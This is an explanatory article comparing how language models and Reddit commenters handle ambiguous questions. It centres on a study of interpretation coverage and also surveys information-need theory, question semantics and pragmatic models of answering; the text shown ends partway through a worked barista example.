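# Breadth and depth in answers to ambiguous questions: language models compared with people

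## What can an answerer do with a question that has several readings?

Many questions have more than one reasonable meaning, so a person or language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) answering one has to decide which meaning to address. An exchange on r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for questions about almost anything, shows how that decision can go wrong. Someone asked, "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" Another user replied that they were more like "honorary" doctors, compared the title with a sister's doctorate in nursing, and pointed out that chiropractors don't go to medical school. The asker thanked them and said the question was really about whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

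The reply was reasonable, but it dealt with title and schooling when the asker cared about legal powers. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) used this exchange to introduce their study of Reddit threads, *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*. They found that language models touch on far more readings per answer than individual people do. Other researchers have reported that some models choose one reading without saying so.

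A reading is one specific question that the asker's words could reasonably express. An information need is what the asker wants to find out, which the wording may express badly. To measure answers, researchers list a question's distinct readings and call this list its interpretation space. Coverage, or breadth, is the share of those readings that an answer addresses. Depth is how fully the answer develops a reading it addresses, with explanation, evidence or steps the asker can use. If the list for the chiropractor question held only title, schooling and prescribing, the Reddit reply would cover two of the three readings, with some depth on the title, but still miss the asker's need.

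### Ambiguity, underspecification and open-endedness

A question is ambiguous when its words have several meanings. "How many universities are located in Cambridge?" could refer to the English city or the one in Massachusetts. Other questions are underspecified, which means their words are clear but a detail is missing. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLM* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?", which leaves out the year.

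Open-endedness is separate from ambiguity. An open-ended question has no yes-or-no answer and often needs a long one, but its meaning can be clear. Srikanth and colleagues give the example of asking how people get the instrumental tracks of pop songs for karaoke when nobody has released those tracks publicly. The question "Is it possible to track a child down from their address?" takes a yes or a no, but it is hard to tell what the asker wants to know.

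Researchers disagree about how to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. Tanjim and colleagues found that one group had classified "Real name of gwen stacy in amazing spiderman?" as missing details, while another had classified it as a gap between the question's literal meaning and what the asker probably meant. For the person answering, the label matters less than the fact that the question still has several readings.

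### How a need becomes a question

Taylor (1962), in *The process of asking questions*, described four levels of information need, from first wanting to know something to asking about it. He returned to them in *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), which drew on interviews with specialist librarians. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words. The conscious need is a rambling, ill-defined mental description of it. The formalized need is a clear question that the person can state. The compromised need is that question recast to suit the person or system that will answer it, for example as keywords for a search engine.

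Someone with a bad back might first feel uneasy about whether a chiropractor will be enough, then wonder vaguely whether chiropractors are proper doctors, and only later ask, "Can a chiropractor prescribe painkillers?" The Reddit post reads as if it was written at the second stage.

Taylor saw the levels as points on a continuum. A skilled reference librarian works backwards along it, from the question as worded to the formalized need and possibly to the conscious one. In a 1968 article of the same title, Taylor gave the example of a request for a directory address that grew into a search on molds. He also observed that people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it.

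Decades later, in *The language of information need*, Ruthven looked for Taylor's two middle levels in more than 1,100 posts to British forums on diabetes, student finance, young motherhood and sexual health. Depending on the forum, between about a third and nearly half of the posts described a situation without a clear question. On average, these posts were more than twice as long as those with a clear question. Sorting the posts took judgement, though a second coder who checked a tenth of them mostly agreed. Ruthven also notes a rival account in which Taylor's levels are different depths of understanding of the same need rather than steps that a person passes through in order.

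Newcomers to a subject may find it especially hard to word a question, because wording it takes knowledge they don't yet have. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, called this an anomalous state of knowledge, in which people recognise that what they know is inadequate but generally can't specify what would fix it. Punya Mishra makes a similar point about students in *Three Questions on Questions* (2026), describing them as people without a map.

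Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tested a version of this idea. Sixty students with little or no knowledge of computers read a manual for a text editor and spoke their questions aloud. Half of them had first practised on a different editor for 25 to 50 minutes. With an easy manual, the untrained students asked about an average of 15.1 concepts and the trained students 5.9. With a technical manual the order reversed, to 12.5 for the untrained and 15.3 for the trained. This second difference was modest, but it grew when Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student was. The experiment counted questions and did not judge how well they were worded. Van der Meij's *Question asking*, a study of fifth graders, comes closer to that. It found that pupils who knew little about a set of words asked fewer specific questions and more global ones when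 they had to produce the questions themselves.

### What would settle the question

On the classical view, someone understands a statement if they know what the world would have to be like for it to be true. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, argues that someone similarly understands a question if they know what information would settle it. That information makes up the question's resolution conditions, which an answerer needs to work out. A person can understand "What is Alice's phone number?" without knowing the number.

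In the formal version, an information state is the set of possible worlds that fit the available information. The meaning of a question Q is Res(Q), the set of information states that resolve it. Q entails another question R when Res(Q) ⊆ Res(R), meaning that any information that resolves Q also resolves R. For example, "What is Alice's number?" entails "Does Alice's number end in a 6?", but the reverse doesn't hold, because knowing that the number ends in a 6 doesn't settle the other digits.

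The facts needed to answer the chiropractor question depend on how it is read. Facts about who uses the title "Dr." settle one reading, and the law on prescribing settles another. Neither answer implies the other, so an answerer can fully resolve the title reading without telling the asker whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

Srikanth and colleagues define a question as poorly posed when answerers cannot identify a dominant reading, even after reasoning about what the asker intended, and so don't know what conditions an answer must meet to resolve it. For example, "Can literature not be about humans?" could be about what counts as literature or about whether a story's main characters can be animals, and each reading requires different information to answer.

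The word "dominant" is important here because most questions have a second reading for anyone who looks hard enough. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous, and that this is one possible reason why their methods could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Their best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were labeled ambiguous.

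A question isn't poorly posed just because the answerer has to think about the asker's intent. "Why is the enrollment period for insurance even a thing?" is slangy and doesn't specify the kind of insurance, but an answerer can easily read it as a question about health insurance. Context often supplies the dominant reading, so the same question can be poorly posed in one place and clear in another. "How do you do happy hour?" could mean many things on a general forum. Srikanth and colleagues point out that on a forum about alcoholism it would probably concern staying sober around drinkers, and on a forum for international students it might concern etiquette.

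### Four ways to respond

An answerer who sees several readings of a question can commit to one, cover several, or ask a clarifying question to find out which one the asker meant. An answerer who commits may or may not say that the chosen reading is an assumption.

| Response | Sample reply to "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" | What happens if the asker meant prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Commit silently | "No, they don't go to medical school." | The asker may take the "no" as an answer about prescribing. |
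| Commit and state the assumption | "If you mean their training, no. They don't go to medical school." | The asker can see the mismatch and ask again. |
| Cover several readings | "Many use the title 'Dr.', but they don't go to medical school. Whether they can prescribe medicines depends on the law where they practise." | The asker finds a brief answer among others. |
| Ask | "Do you mean their title, their training, or whether they can prescribe medicines?" | The asker can get a full answer, but has to reply first. |

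Tanjim and colleagues compare three of the techniques that developers use. In one, the system rewrites the question and answers the new version, which amounts to committing silently. They rate this as high-risk when the rewrite is wrong, because the user doesn't see it. They rate a long answer that presents every valid reading as low-risk, and a clarifying question as having no risk. The last rating seems generous, because a clarifying question takes up the asker's time, and someone still at Taylor's conscious level may not know which option to pick. The comparison also leaves out stating the assumption, which adds only a few words and lets the asker see a wrong guess.

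The number of readings also affects the choice. *AQuA* (2026), a paper on questions about images, starts from the observation that people may infer the answer from context, give all the answers when only a few are viable, or ask for clarification. When someone asks "What shape is this furniture?" about a photograph full of furniture, the paper's sample response asks which piece they mean.

People also mix these responses. In another exchange from the Reddit data, someone asked whether a siren's tone depends on the emergency vehicle's speed. The answerer asked whether they meant the higher pitch as the vehicle approaches, assumed so, and explained the Doppler effect straight away. The asker had actually wanted to know how different siren sounds are triggered. Because the answerer had stated the assumption, the asker could correct it in one short reply.

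### Doubt about the question and doubt about the facts

"Hedging" has two senses in discussions of such answers. An answerer can hedge across readings, by addressing several because the asker might have meant any of them. An answerer can also hedge about the facts, by adding something like "this may be wrong". Cole and colleagues call the underlying doubts denotational uncertainty (what does the question mean?) and epistemic uncertainty (what is the correct answer, given that meaning?). They combine the two in one formula:

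P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q)

Here q is the question as worded, a is an answer, and d is a reading; the sum runs over all the readings. Suppose an answerer thinks the chiropractor question is equally likely to be about the title or about prescribing, and is certain that the answer is "yes" for the title and "no" for prescribing. The probability of "yes" is then 0.5. It is also 0.5 for an answerer who is sure which reading the asker meant but has no idea whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The first should check what the asker meant and the second should look up the facts, but you can't tell them apart from the figure of 0.5. Cole and colleagues found this problem in PaLM, a Google language model. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were somewhat useful for assessing doubt about the facts, but not for detecting doubt about the meaning.

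An answer can hedge about the facts without hedging about the reading, or the reverse. One Reddit user asked why the TI-84, a calculator common in American schools, is still "so huge" when a phone can do much more. The asker meant bulky, but the answerer took "huge" to mean popular and explained why teachers insist on that model. The answerer began with "I'm going to guess", which hedged about the facts but not about the reading. The person who answered the siren question checked the reading but stated the physics without hedging.

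### Compatible and rival readings

Readings of a question are compatible when their answers can all be true together, as with several aspects of one subject. One response can cover them all, and the answers can share sentences. Rival readings have conflicting answers, so an answer to one misleads an asker who meant another. The question about Argentina's goals has rival readings, because the total for one tournament is usually wrong for the next.

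Search-engine researchers have made a similar distinction. Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, describe a public test of search systems in which the organisers labelled each of 50 queries "ambiguous" or "faceted". "The current" was ambiguous because it could refer to a radio programme in Minnesota, a newspaper in New Jersey, another in Hartford, or a magazine in San Antonio. The organisers assumed that someone looking for one of these would have no interest in the others. "Volvo" was faceted because a person who wants reviews of one model may also want a dealer or spare parts.

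Clarke and colleagues sorted queries by what they assumed searchers would want, so their categories don't exactly match rival and compatible readings. A link to the wrong newspaper wastes a moment without misleading anyone, but a prose answer can do more harm because the asker may not notice that it addresses a different reading.

The length of the answer also limits how many readings it can cover. If someone asks whether a chiropractor is a doctor, a few sentences can truthfully cover the chiropractor's title, training and prescribing powers. An answerer who gives only one word has to choose among them. "Yes" is right about the title and "no" is right about medical school, but an asker who wanted to know about prescribing can't tell which one the answerer meant.

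## How do language models and Reddit answerers differ in the readings they address?

In the Reddit study, a single language model answer touched on 77% of a question's listed readings on average, while a single human comment touched on 44%. Srikanth and colleagues typically listed about nine readings per question, so that is roughly seven readings per model answer and four per comment. The gap is wide, but four is still more than you'd expect from people who settle on one meaning and answer only that.

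### Choosing the questions

Srikanth and colleagues used an archive of r/NoStupidQuestions posts up to 2022. They kept posts with at least five upvotes and a title that looked like a request for information, which left 216,089 posts. They then looked for comments that the original asker had replied to, because a reply can show whether the answerer understood the question. Askers had replied to 142,878 comments, 7% of the total.

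Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, classed 11.9% of these replies as showing that the answer met the asker's need and 9.4% as showing that it didn't. Most of the rest gave no clear feedback.

Of the final 500 questions, 400 (80%) came from exchanges with a dissatisfied asker and 100 from exchanges with a satisfied one. Failures are heavily overrepresented, since only about 44% of all the replies with clear feedback were negative. The results describe questions that at least one person had probably misread, which may differ from typical questions on the forum.

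### Listing the readings

GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, wrote the lists. Each received only the post's title and a prompt to write readings that were specific, clear and as diverse as possible. Together they produced about 11.5 readings per question.

Many of these readings overlapped, so Srikanth and colleagues removed near-duplicates. They turned each reading into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two readings whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.85 (vectors pointing in the same direction score 1). They kept one reading from each group in which every reading was linked to every other. That left 4,680 readings, or about 9.3 per question.

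For "Why don't cashiers just have chairs?" the models' list covers health and legal reasons, the history of the practice, the cost to businesses, how cashiers feel about it and whether customers prefer standing cashiers. Some of these are different meanings of the question, but others are more like subtopics of cashier seating.

Two outside annotators checked 100 of the listed readings and judged that 76% reasonably followed from the question. To test whether the lists missed any readings, the researchers had six undergraduates who play Quiz Bowl, a trivia competition, write their own for 30 of the questions. On average, 78% of the students' readings also appeared on the models' lists.

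### Matching answers to readings

Srikanth and colleagues used a third model, Flan-T5-XXL, to identify which readings each answer addressed. Given one answer and one reading at a time, it either copied out a passage that answered the reading or indicated that there was none. An answer could match any number of readings. They deliberately chose a fairly weak model because they expected it to find fewer passages that weren't there. One of them checked 100 of its judgements and found that 87% were valid.

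The standard for a match was loose. An answer "addressed" a reading if it contained something relevant to it, so "touched on" is a better description. In one worked example from the matcher's instructions, taken from the chiropractor thread, the reading is whether patients call their chiropractor "doctor". The example accepts a remark about when the commenter would personally call someone "Dr.", though this doesn't show what patients do.

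The researchers then ran the same matcher on answers from twelve models, which ranged from about 2 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered each question once, given only the title and an instruction to use five sentences or fewer. The researchers set this limit to encourage models to focus on their most likely readings instead of hedging or giving too much information.

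Matching errors alone probably can't explain the gap. For the models' 77% to fall to 44%, about 43% of their matches would have to be false and all the human matches valid. The published check found that 13% of matches were invalid, but the researchers describe it in connection with Reddit comments and give no separate figure for model answers. Model prose often echoes the wording of the question, which might help the matcher find a passage.

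### Twelve models with nearly the same score

The models' scores ranged from 75.2% for the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite to 79.6% for GPT-4o mini. Within families, larger models scored slightly higher. Gemma 2 scored 75.7% with 2 billion parameters and 79.0% with 9 billion, while Llama 3 scored 75.8% with 8 billion and 78.0% with 70 billion.

This is surprisingly flat, since the largest of these models have far more knowledge than the smallest. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) counts how many of an ambiguous question's correct answers a model can produce, and reports a clearer effect of capability, with larger models tending to produce more. For example, a model can give both answers to a question about *The Jungle Book* only if its knowledge includes both films.

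The difference probably lies in what the two papers count. Srikanth and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether answers were accurate, so a small model can mention the law on chiropractors' prescriptions, get it wrong, and still score for that reading. Their coverage figures may reflect how models write more than what they know. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that training models on people's satisfaction with answers may have encouraged this breadth.

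For 84% of questions, the twelve models together addressed every reading that the people in the thread addressed. This result is weaker than it sounds, because twelve broad answers pooled together will cover most of any list of readings. Most of the Reddit threads had between two and ten comments.

In the other 16% of questions, someone on Reddit addressed a reading that none of the twelve models did. The models must have been leaving out the same readings. If each model had a 77% chance of addressing any given reading, independently of the others, all twelve would miss a particular reading only about twice in a hundred million tries, and their pooled answers would almost never leave anything out.

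Other researchers have found this kind of sameness across models. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and models on 195 *New York Times* debates. It found that 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the range of human responses language models reach. The tasks were thinking of uses for everyday objects, naming words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They took one sample of human responses as the target and counted a response as reached if a model had produced something close to it in meaning. A second human sample of the same size reached about 89% of the target. Models reached 35% to 47% on average, depending on the task, and when several models were pooled, each additional model raised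 the share by less.

These findings are consistent with the Reddit study. A model can address many readings in one answer while other models address much the same ones, so for some purposes the twelve models are closer to one broad answerer than to twelve separate ones.

### Did people answer fewer readings in more depth?

Srikanth and colleagues describe people as "precision-oriented" and models as "recall-oriented", terms that come from research on search engines. Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and coverage is a form of recall. Precision here would be the share of an answer's readings that the asker wanted, which the researchers didn't calculate. They also say that people negotiate the meaning of a question with the asker, and they give examples but don't count how often this happened.

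The study did not measure depth, so it can't show whether people answer a few readings deeply while models skim many. Three paragraphs on the law of prescribing and a passing mention of prescriptions each count as one reading addressed.

The five-sentence limit on the models' answers makes the comparison harder still, because Reddit users had no such limit. A model that addresses seven readings in five sentences averages at least 1.4 readings per sentence, which leaves little room to develop any of them. If someone compared the two sets of answers for depth and found the models shallow, the instruction could be the reason.

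In the list for "Can literature not be about humans?", one sentence can count towards several readings. The seven readings include whether literature can focus on non-human characters, whether it can centre on animals or nature, whether non-human beings can narrate it, and whether there are works with no human characters. A sentence about a novel narrated by a horse in a world of horses would at least partly address all four. These readings are compatible, and some are near-paraphrases that the duplicate filter did not remove. An answer may need only two or three separate points to cover all seven.

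People benefit from this too, because a one-line comment naming such a novel could score as well as a model's paragraph. This partly explains how an ordinary Reddit comment can touch on four readings.

The researchers don't report the length of the comments or the model answers, which rules out comparing coverage at equal length. If the average comment was two sentences long, people covered about two readings per sentence, more than a model that used all five sentences. If the average was eight sentences, they covered about half a reading per sentence.

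Without instructions about length, models tend to write more than people. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) finds that models including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 usually wrote responses much longer than the reference answers in several datasets. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), all three models tested wrote longer answers than human therapists and used more hedging words.

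A survey experiment gives some idea of how much length might matter. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 American crowdworkers about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, then used signs such as pasted text to identify answers that a language model had probably written. The suspected AI answers named a median of four themes, against one for the others, and ran to 31 words, against 12. They had four times the themes in about two and a half times the words, so length could account for much of the difference but perhaps not all of it. Xu and Malkin could not be certain which answers came from a model, and naming themes in an opinion is a different task from interpreting a question.

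*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) compares YouTube comments written by people and by models, and it controls for length, which the Reddit study does not. Its experimenters generated model comments in set length bands to match the lengths of the human ones. Anyone repeating the Reddit study could do the same.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, describes a submission in which four human reviewers found 14 valid flaws between them and an AI reviewer also found 14. Half of the human reviewers' points concerned the design of the experiments. The AI reviewer spread its points more evenly across four broad categories, including the limits of the work, about which the human reviewers raised only two points. This fits the idea that people concentrate their points and models spread them out, even when they make the same number. But this is only one submission, and finding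 many flaws in one area isn't quite the same as explaining one reading fully.

Models addressed more of the listed readings than people did, even under a length limit meant to make them choose. It is unknown whether they would still do so in answers as short as the Reddit comments.

### What people could see

The models saw only the title of each post. Many Reddit posts also have a body, where the asker can add background, and the people answering could read it. Srikanth and colleagues left the body out to treat all the questions alike, since some posts had none and others had several paragraphs. They list this as a limitation of the study.

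Text below a question's title could matter a great deal, because people could read it and the models could not. One of the questions was "Why can't I get drunk?" If the asker had added below the title that eight beers the night before had done nothing, a person reading this would have no reason to mention the legal drinking age, but a model that saw only the title might. The models that wrote the list of readings also saw only the title, so the list would still include the drinking age. The person's answer would then have lower coverage because it left out a reading that the asker had already ruled out.

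Reddit commenters could also read each other's answers, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this may affect which reading a later commenter chooses. A commenter who sees that someone has already explained the schooling of chiropractors can skip that and discuss prescribing. The thread as a whole could therefore be broad even if each comment is narrow. If five people each addressed 44% of a list of readings and chose independently, together they would cover about 94% of it. Real commenters probably overlap more than that, but an asker who reads the whole thread may still see as many readings as a model's answer would contain.

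The 44% and 77% figures fairly describe what each side wrote. They are weaker evidence that people and models respond differently to the same question, because in many cases the two were given different questions. Some posts had no body text, and comparing only the answers to those posts would remove part of this problem without requiring new data.

### Who wrote the list

Models wrote the lists of readings, so the lists might favour models. In particular, they might favour GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, which wrote them and were also among the twelve models tested. These two scored near the top, at 79.3% and 79.0%, but GPT-4o mini and Athene V2 scored slightly higher, and even the lowest scorer was only about four points behind. Writing the lists doesn't seem to have given either model much of an advantage over the others.

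A shared advantage is harder to rule out, because models asked to list readings of a question tend to list subtopics, and they may cover the same subtopics when they answer it. The students seem to have imagined why somebody would ask the question. For the question about cashiers, one of their readings was why only a particular store lets its cashiers sit. For a question about whether doctors ever work outside their specialty, they suggested "When can I trust my doctor?", while the models' readings were about emergencies, staff shortages and regulations.

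A comment gets no credit for answering a reading that isn't on the list written by the models. For example, when someone asked about the resting position of the tongue, one answerer explained that it depends on the speaker's native language, which the asker hadn't thought of and the list didn't include.

The validation figures give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. In the three printed examples, the students wrote seven, five and four readings. If the models' lists missed 22% of such readings, they missed about one per question. The table shows the averages under the assumptions least favorable to the models.

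| Assumption | Average comment | Average model answer |
|---|---|---|
| The list as it stands | 44% | 77% |
| Remove the doubtful 24% of readings, supposing models addressed all of them and people none | 58% | 70% |
| Add one missing reading per question, supposing every person addressed it and no model did | 49% | 70% |
| Make both changes | 63% | 61% |

Even under these extreme assumptions, neither change closes the gap by itself, though both together do. The real errors are unlikely to be so one-sided, so the models' answers were probably broader, but the gap could be much smaller than 33 points.

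All twelve models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the study with newer ones. In the closest later work, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, and measured how many of the viewpoints these people gave on 60 questions appeared in the answers of eight models. On average, models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

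That is about half the coverage that the Reddit study found. The comparison is loose because a viewpoint on a contested issue is different from a reading of an unclear question. People deciding whether an answer represents their view are also probably stricter than a program looking for a relevant passage. There were no human-written answers to compare, so people might have scored even lower. But the result suggests that the 77% figure depends partly on the list and the matching program.

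Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, break the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and check how many of these claims a model's answer covers. Researchers could use a similar method to build a list of readings from Reddit answers. That list would favour people unless the researchers tested it on a second group of commenters, as Yang and colleagues did with their second human sample.

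### Measuring agreement between answerers

Coverage describes single answers. Srikanth and colleagues also examined whether a question's answerers agreed on its meaning, because they consider a question poorly posed when no reading dominates. They measured this agreement in three steps.

For each reading, they added up the upvotes of all the comments that addressed it. Call this total nᵢ for reading i. They then turned the totals into shares that sum to 1, using a function known as softmax:

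pᵢ = exp(nᵢ) / Σ exp(nⱼ)

Finally, they calculated the entropy of the shares, which measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one reading has the entire share and highest when all readings have equal shares. For three readings, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A high value means the question is poorly posed.

Suppose the chiropractor question has three readings: title, schooling and prescribing. A comment on the title has 4 upvotes, a comment on schooling has 6, and nobody mentions prescribing, so it counts as 0. Softmax turns these counts into shares of about 0.12, 0.88 and 0.002, with an entropy of about 0.38 nats. By this measure schooling is clearly dominant, although it received only 60% of the upvotes.

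This happens because softmax depends only on the difference between vote totals. Each extra vote multiplies a reading's weight by about 2.7. With 300 votes for one reading and 301 for another, the shares are 0.27 and 0.73, just as they would be with 0 votes and 1. With 300 and 310, the second reading gets nearly all the weight. A reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper raised a similar concern, asking whether they treated 300 votes against 301 as a real difference in popularity. They replied that their results held up when they checked.

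The table compares softmax with simple proportions, in which a reading with 60% of the votes gets a share of 0.6.

| Votes for title, schooling, prescribing | What happened | Entropy with softmax | Entropy with simple proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 0 | A small thread splits 40/60 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 40, 60, 0 | A busy thread splits 40/60 | almost 0 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | One comment with one upvote addresses the title | 0.98 | 0 |
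| 6, 6, 6 | One comment with six upvotes addresses everything | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Busy threads therefore look more unanimous than quiet ones with the same split of opinion. A quiet thread can look confused even when its only answerer chose a single reading. In the last row, one broad comment produces the maximum entropy although nobody has disagreed, a separate problem that simple proportions don't fix. "Can literature not be about humans?" is one of the paper's main examples of a poorly posed question, and answers from both people and models are spread almost evenly over its seven readings. Since those readings overlap so much, the even spread may show only that most answers fitted most of them.

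Model answers have no upvotes, so each one counts as a single vote and no reading can have more than 12. A popular Reddit comment can have hundreds. People's distributions can therefore be much more sharply peaked than the models', even if both groups are equally divided. But small differences in how many models address each reading can also look large. If all twelve models addressed schooling, ten addressed the title and six addressed prescribing, the shares would again be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

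Srikanth and colleagues report that when people converged on a reading, the models tended either to converge on a different one or to stay spread out. For "Why can't I get drunk?", the dominant reading among people was whether the asker was drinking in a way that doesn't lead to intoxication, while models addressed the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. The example is convincing at least as evidence that the two groups brought up different things. But raw upvotes alone would produce some cases where people converged and models stayed spread out, and the models' most common reading for any one question may have led by only one or two models. The researchers also note that models usually included at least something on the reading people preferred, so much of the difference is in emphasis.

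Two checks give some support for the measure. In an appendix, the researchers discuss other ways of turning totals into shares, including simple proportions, and say the choice didn't change their findings, though they don't show the comparison. They also asked two people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each reading was to match the asker's need, using the 50 questions with the lowest entropy and the 50 with the highest. The raters saw only the question and the list of readings. Their ratings were more spread out for the high-entropy questions, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

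The measure seems to separate the clearest questions from the least clear, but it is less reliable for comparing a busy thread with a quiet one, or people with models. Overlapping readings would also raise the raters' entropy, since anyone who finds one reading likely will find its paraphrase likely too.

None of this affects the 44% and 77% figures, which are plain averages of the share of listed readings each answer matched and don't use upvotes or softmax.

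### What the askers' replies show

Upvotes come from other readers, who can't be sure what the asker wanted. The askers' own replies are better evidence, and they often suggested a reading other than the popular one.

When a reply showed that an answer had missed the point, expert linguists rewrote the question to express what the asker had meant. Srikanth and colleagues report that these rewrites were always further in meaning from the dominant reading than the original question was. This is partly because of how they chose the cases, since an asker who says "that's not what I meant" is often rejecting the reading most people would choose. Even so, an answerer who picks the most popular reading will sometimes be wrong, and the votes won't show it.

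Askers also sometimes welcomed answers to less common readings. Replies to comments that addressed a non-dominant reading were 11% more likely to express satisfaction when the question had high entropy than when it had low entropy. The researchers think these answerers had reasoned carefully about what the asker might want. There may be a simpler explanation, since the researchers also observed that satisfying answers to such questions tended to contain more information, or something the asker hadn't considered. The answer about tongues and native languages was one of these.

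They also found that most comments with asker feedback addressed a non-dominant reading. This is less informative than it sounds, because the average comment addressed about four readings and usually only one can be dominant. Nearly any comment will therefore address a non-dominant reading.

Askers gave feedback on a larger share of comments when entropy was high (correlation 0.44). The researchers take this as a sign that these askers were still working out what they wanted to know. Thread size could produce the same pattern, because an asker can more easily reply to two of three comments than to most of 500, and quiet threads tend to have higher entropy because of the way softmax handles votes. The researchers don't report a correlation adjusted for thread size.

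Their explanation fits some of the exchanges. In one, someone responding to "Can literature not be about humans?" asked whether the question was about whether people can write biology textbooks. The asker replied that it was probably about whether they can count as literature, and added, "but I'm not sure myself".

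## How do people decide what to put in an answer?

On average, a Reddit comment touched on 44% of a question's listed readings, compared with 77% for a model's answer. Linguists who study ordinary conversation think people guess what an asker wants to do with the answer, then mention only what helps with that. This may explain why people leave so much out.

In their standard example, a barista has run out of iced tea but still has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. A customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" answers the question completely, but most people would find it natural to add that there is iced coffee. Hardly anyone would mention the Chardonnay, although it is just as available.

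### The decision behind the question

*Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) argues that people ask questions to help them make decisions. A decision involves the actions open to the asker, the probability of each possible situation, and the utility of each action (how good its result would be). Information helps if it lets the asker choose better. When someone asks, "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", naming one nearby shop is enough even if dozens sell them, because the asker only needs one place to go.

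Measuring exactly how much an answer helps is harder. In *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, Benz (2004) objected to a measure van Rooy had used, which credits an answer only if it changes what the asker will do. Suppose both people think there is a 2/3 chance that the station sells Italian newspapers and, independently, a 1/3 chance that the Palace does, so the asker plans to go to the station. If getting a newspaper is worth 1, "The Palace has them" scores 1/3 on this measure and "The station has them" scores 0, even though either answer gets the asker a newspaper.

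Van Rooy's 2003 paper also includes a measure that compares the asker's prospects before and after the answer. On this measure, both answers score 1/3, as they should. But "The station doesn't have them" saves the asker a wasted trip and still scores −1/3, because the asker's chances fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

Benz's solution was that the answerer should choose the reply that, given what the answerer knows, gives the asker the best chance of success. Someone who knows only that the station has no Italian newspapers should say so, because the asker will then try the Palace and have a 1/3 chance of success instead of none. Benz and van Rooij (also spelled van Rooy) later combined their approaches in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*. In their model, the speaker works out what the listener would do after each possible statement and picks the statement that leads to the best result.

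The most helpful reply may not answer the question. In another of Benz's examples, someone in Berlin wants to catch the next train to Potsdam and asks where to buy a ticket. Someone could reply that there are no ticket inspectors on the trains today, which would help the person get to Potsdam without telling them where to buy a ticket.

### A model of the answerer

*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a model of how people answer yes-or-no questions. The model starts with an imaginary barista who replies only "yes" or "no". A customer who expects such a reply will ask directly about the drink they want most, so someone who wants wine is unlikely to ask about iced tea.

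A more thoughtful barista can reason backwards from the question to the customer's goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the question is proportional to how likely someone with that goal would be to ask it, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. The barista then scores each possible reply. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, give the formula in an appendix. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

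R₁(r | q) = SM_α( E_D[ (1 − β) × (−KL) + β × V(D | r, q) − C(r) ] )

- R₁(r | q) is the probability that the answerer gives reply r to question q.
- D is a decision that the asker might be facing. E_D is the average over these decisions, weighted by how likely each one is given the question.
- V(D | r, q) is how well the asker can expect to do in that decision after hearing the reply.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the asker's beliefs after the reply are from the answerer's. It is 0 when they match, so the minus sign rewards informative replies.
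- β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to helping with the decision rather than to informing the asker generally.
- C(r) is the cost of producing the reply.
- SM_α is softmax, the same function that turned upvotes into shares in the Reddit study. A higher α makes the answerer choose the best-scoring reply more consistently.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that the customer wants something like iced tea and a 20% chance that they want something fizzy. Iced coffee is worth 6 to the first kind of customer and 3 to the second, while soda is worth 3 to the first and 6 to the second. Chardonnay is worth 1 to both, the same as leaving with nothing. Each drink the barista mentions lowers the answer's value by 1. Setting β and α to 1 removes the KL term and keeps the calculation short.

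Mentioning only iced coffee has an expected usefulness of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. Subtracting the penalty of 1 gives a score of 4.4. If the barista lists several drinks, the customer can take whichever suits them best.

| What the barista adds to "no" | Usefulness | Cost | Score | Share of replies | Share if mentioning drinks cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced coffee | 5.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 47% | 21% |
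| Iced coffee and soda | 6.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 32% | 38% |
| All three drinks | 6.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 12% | 38% |
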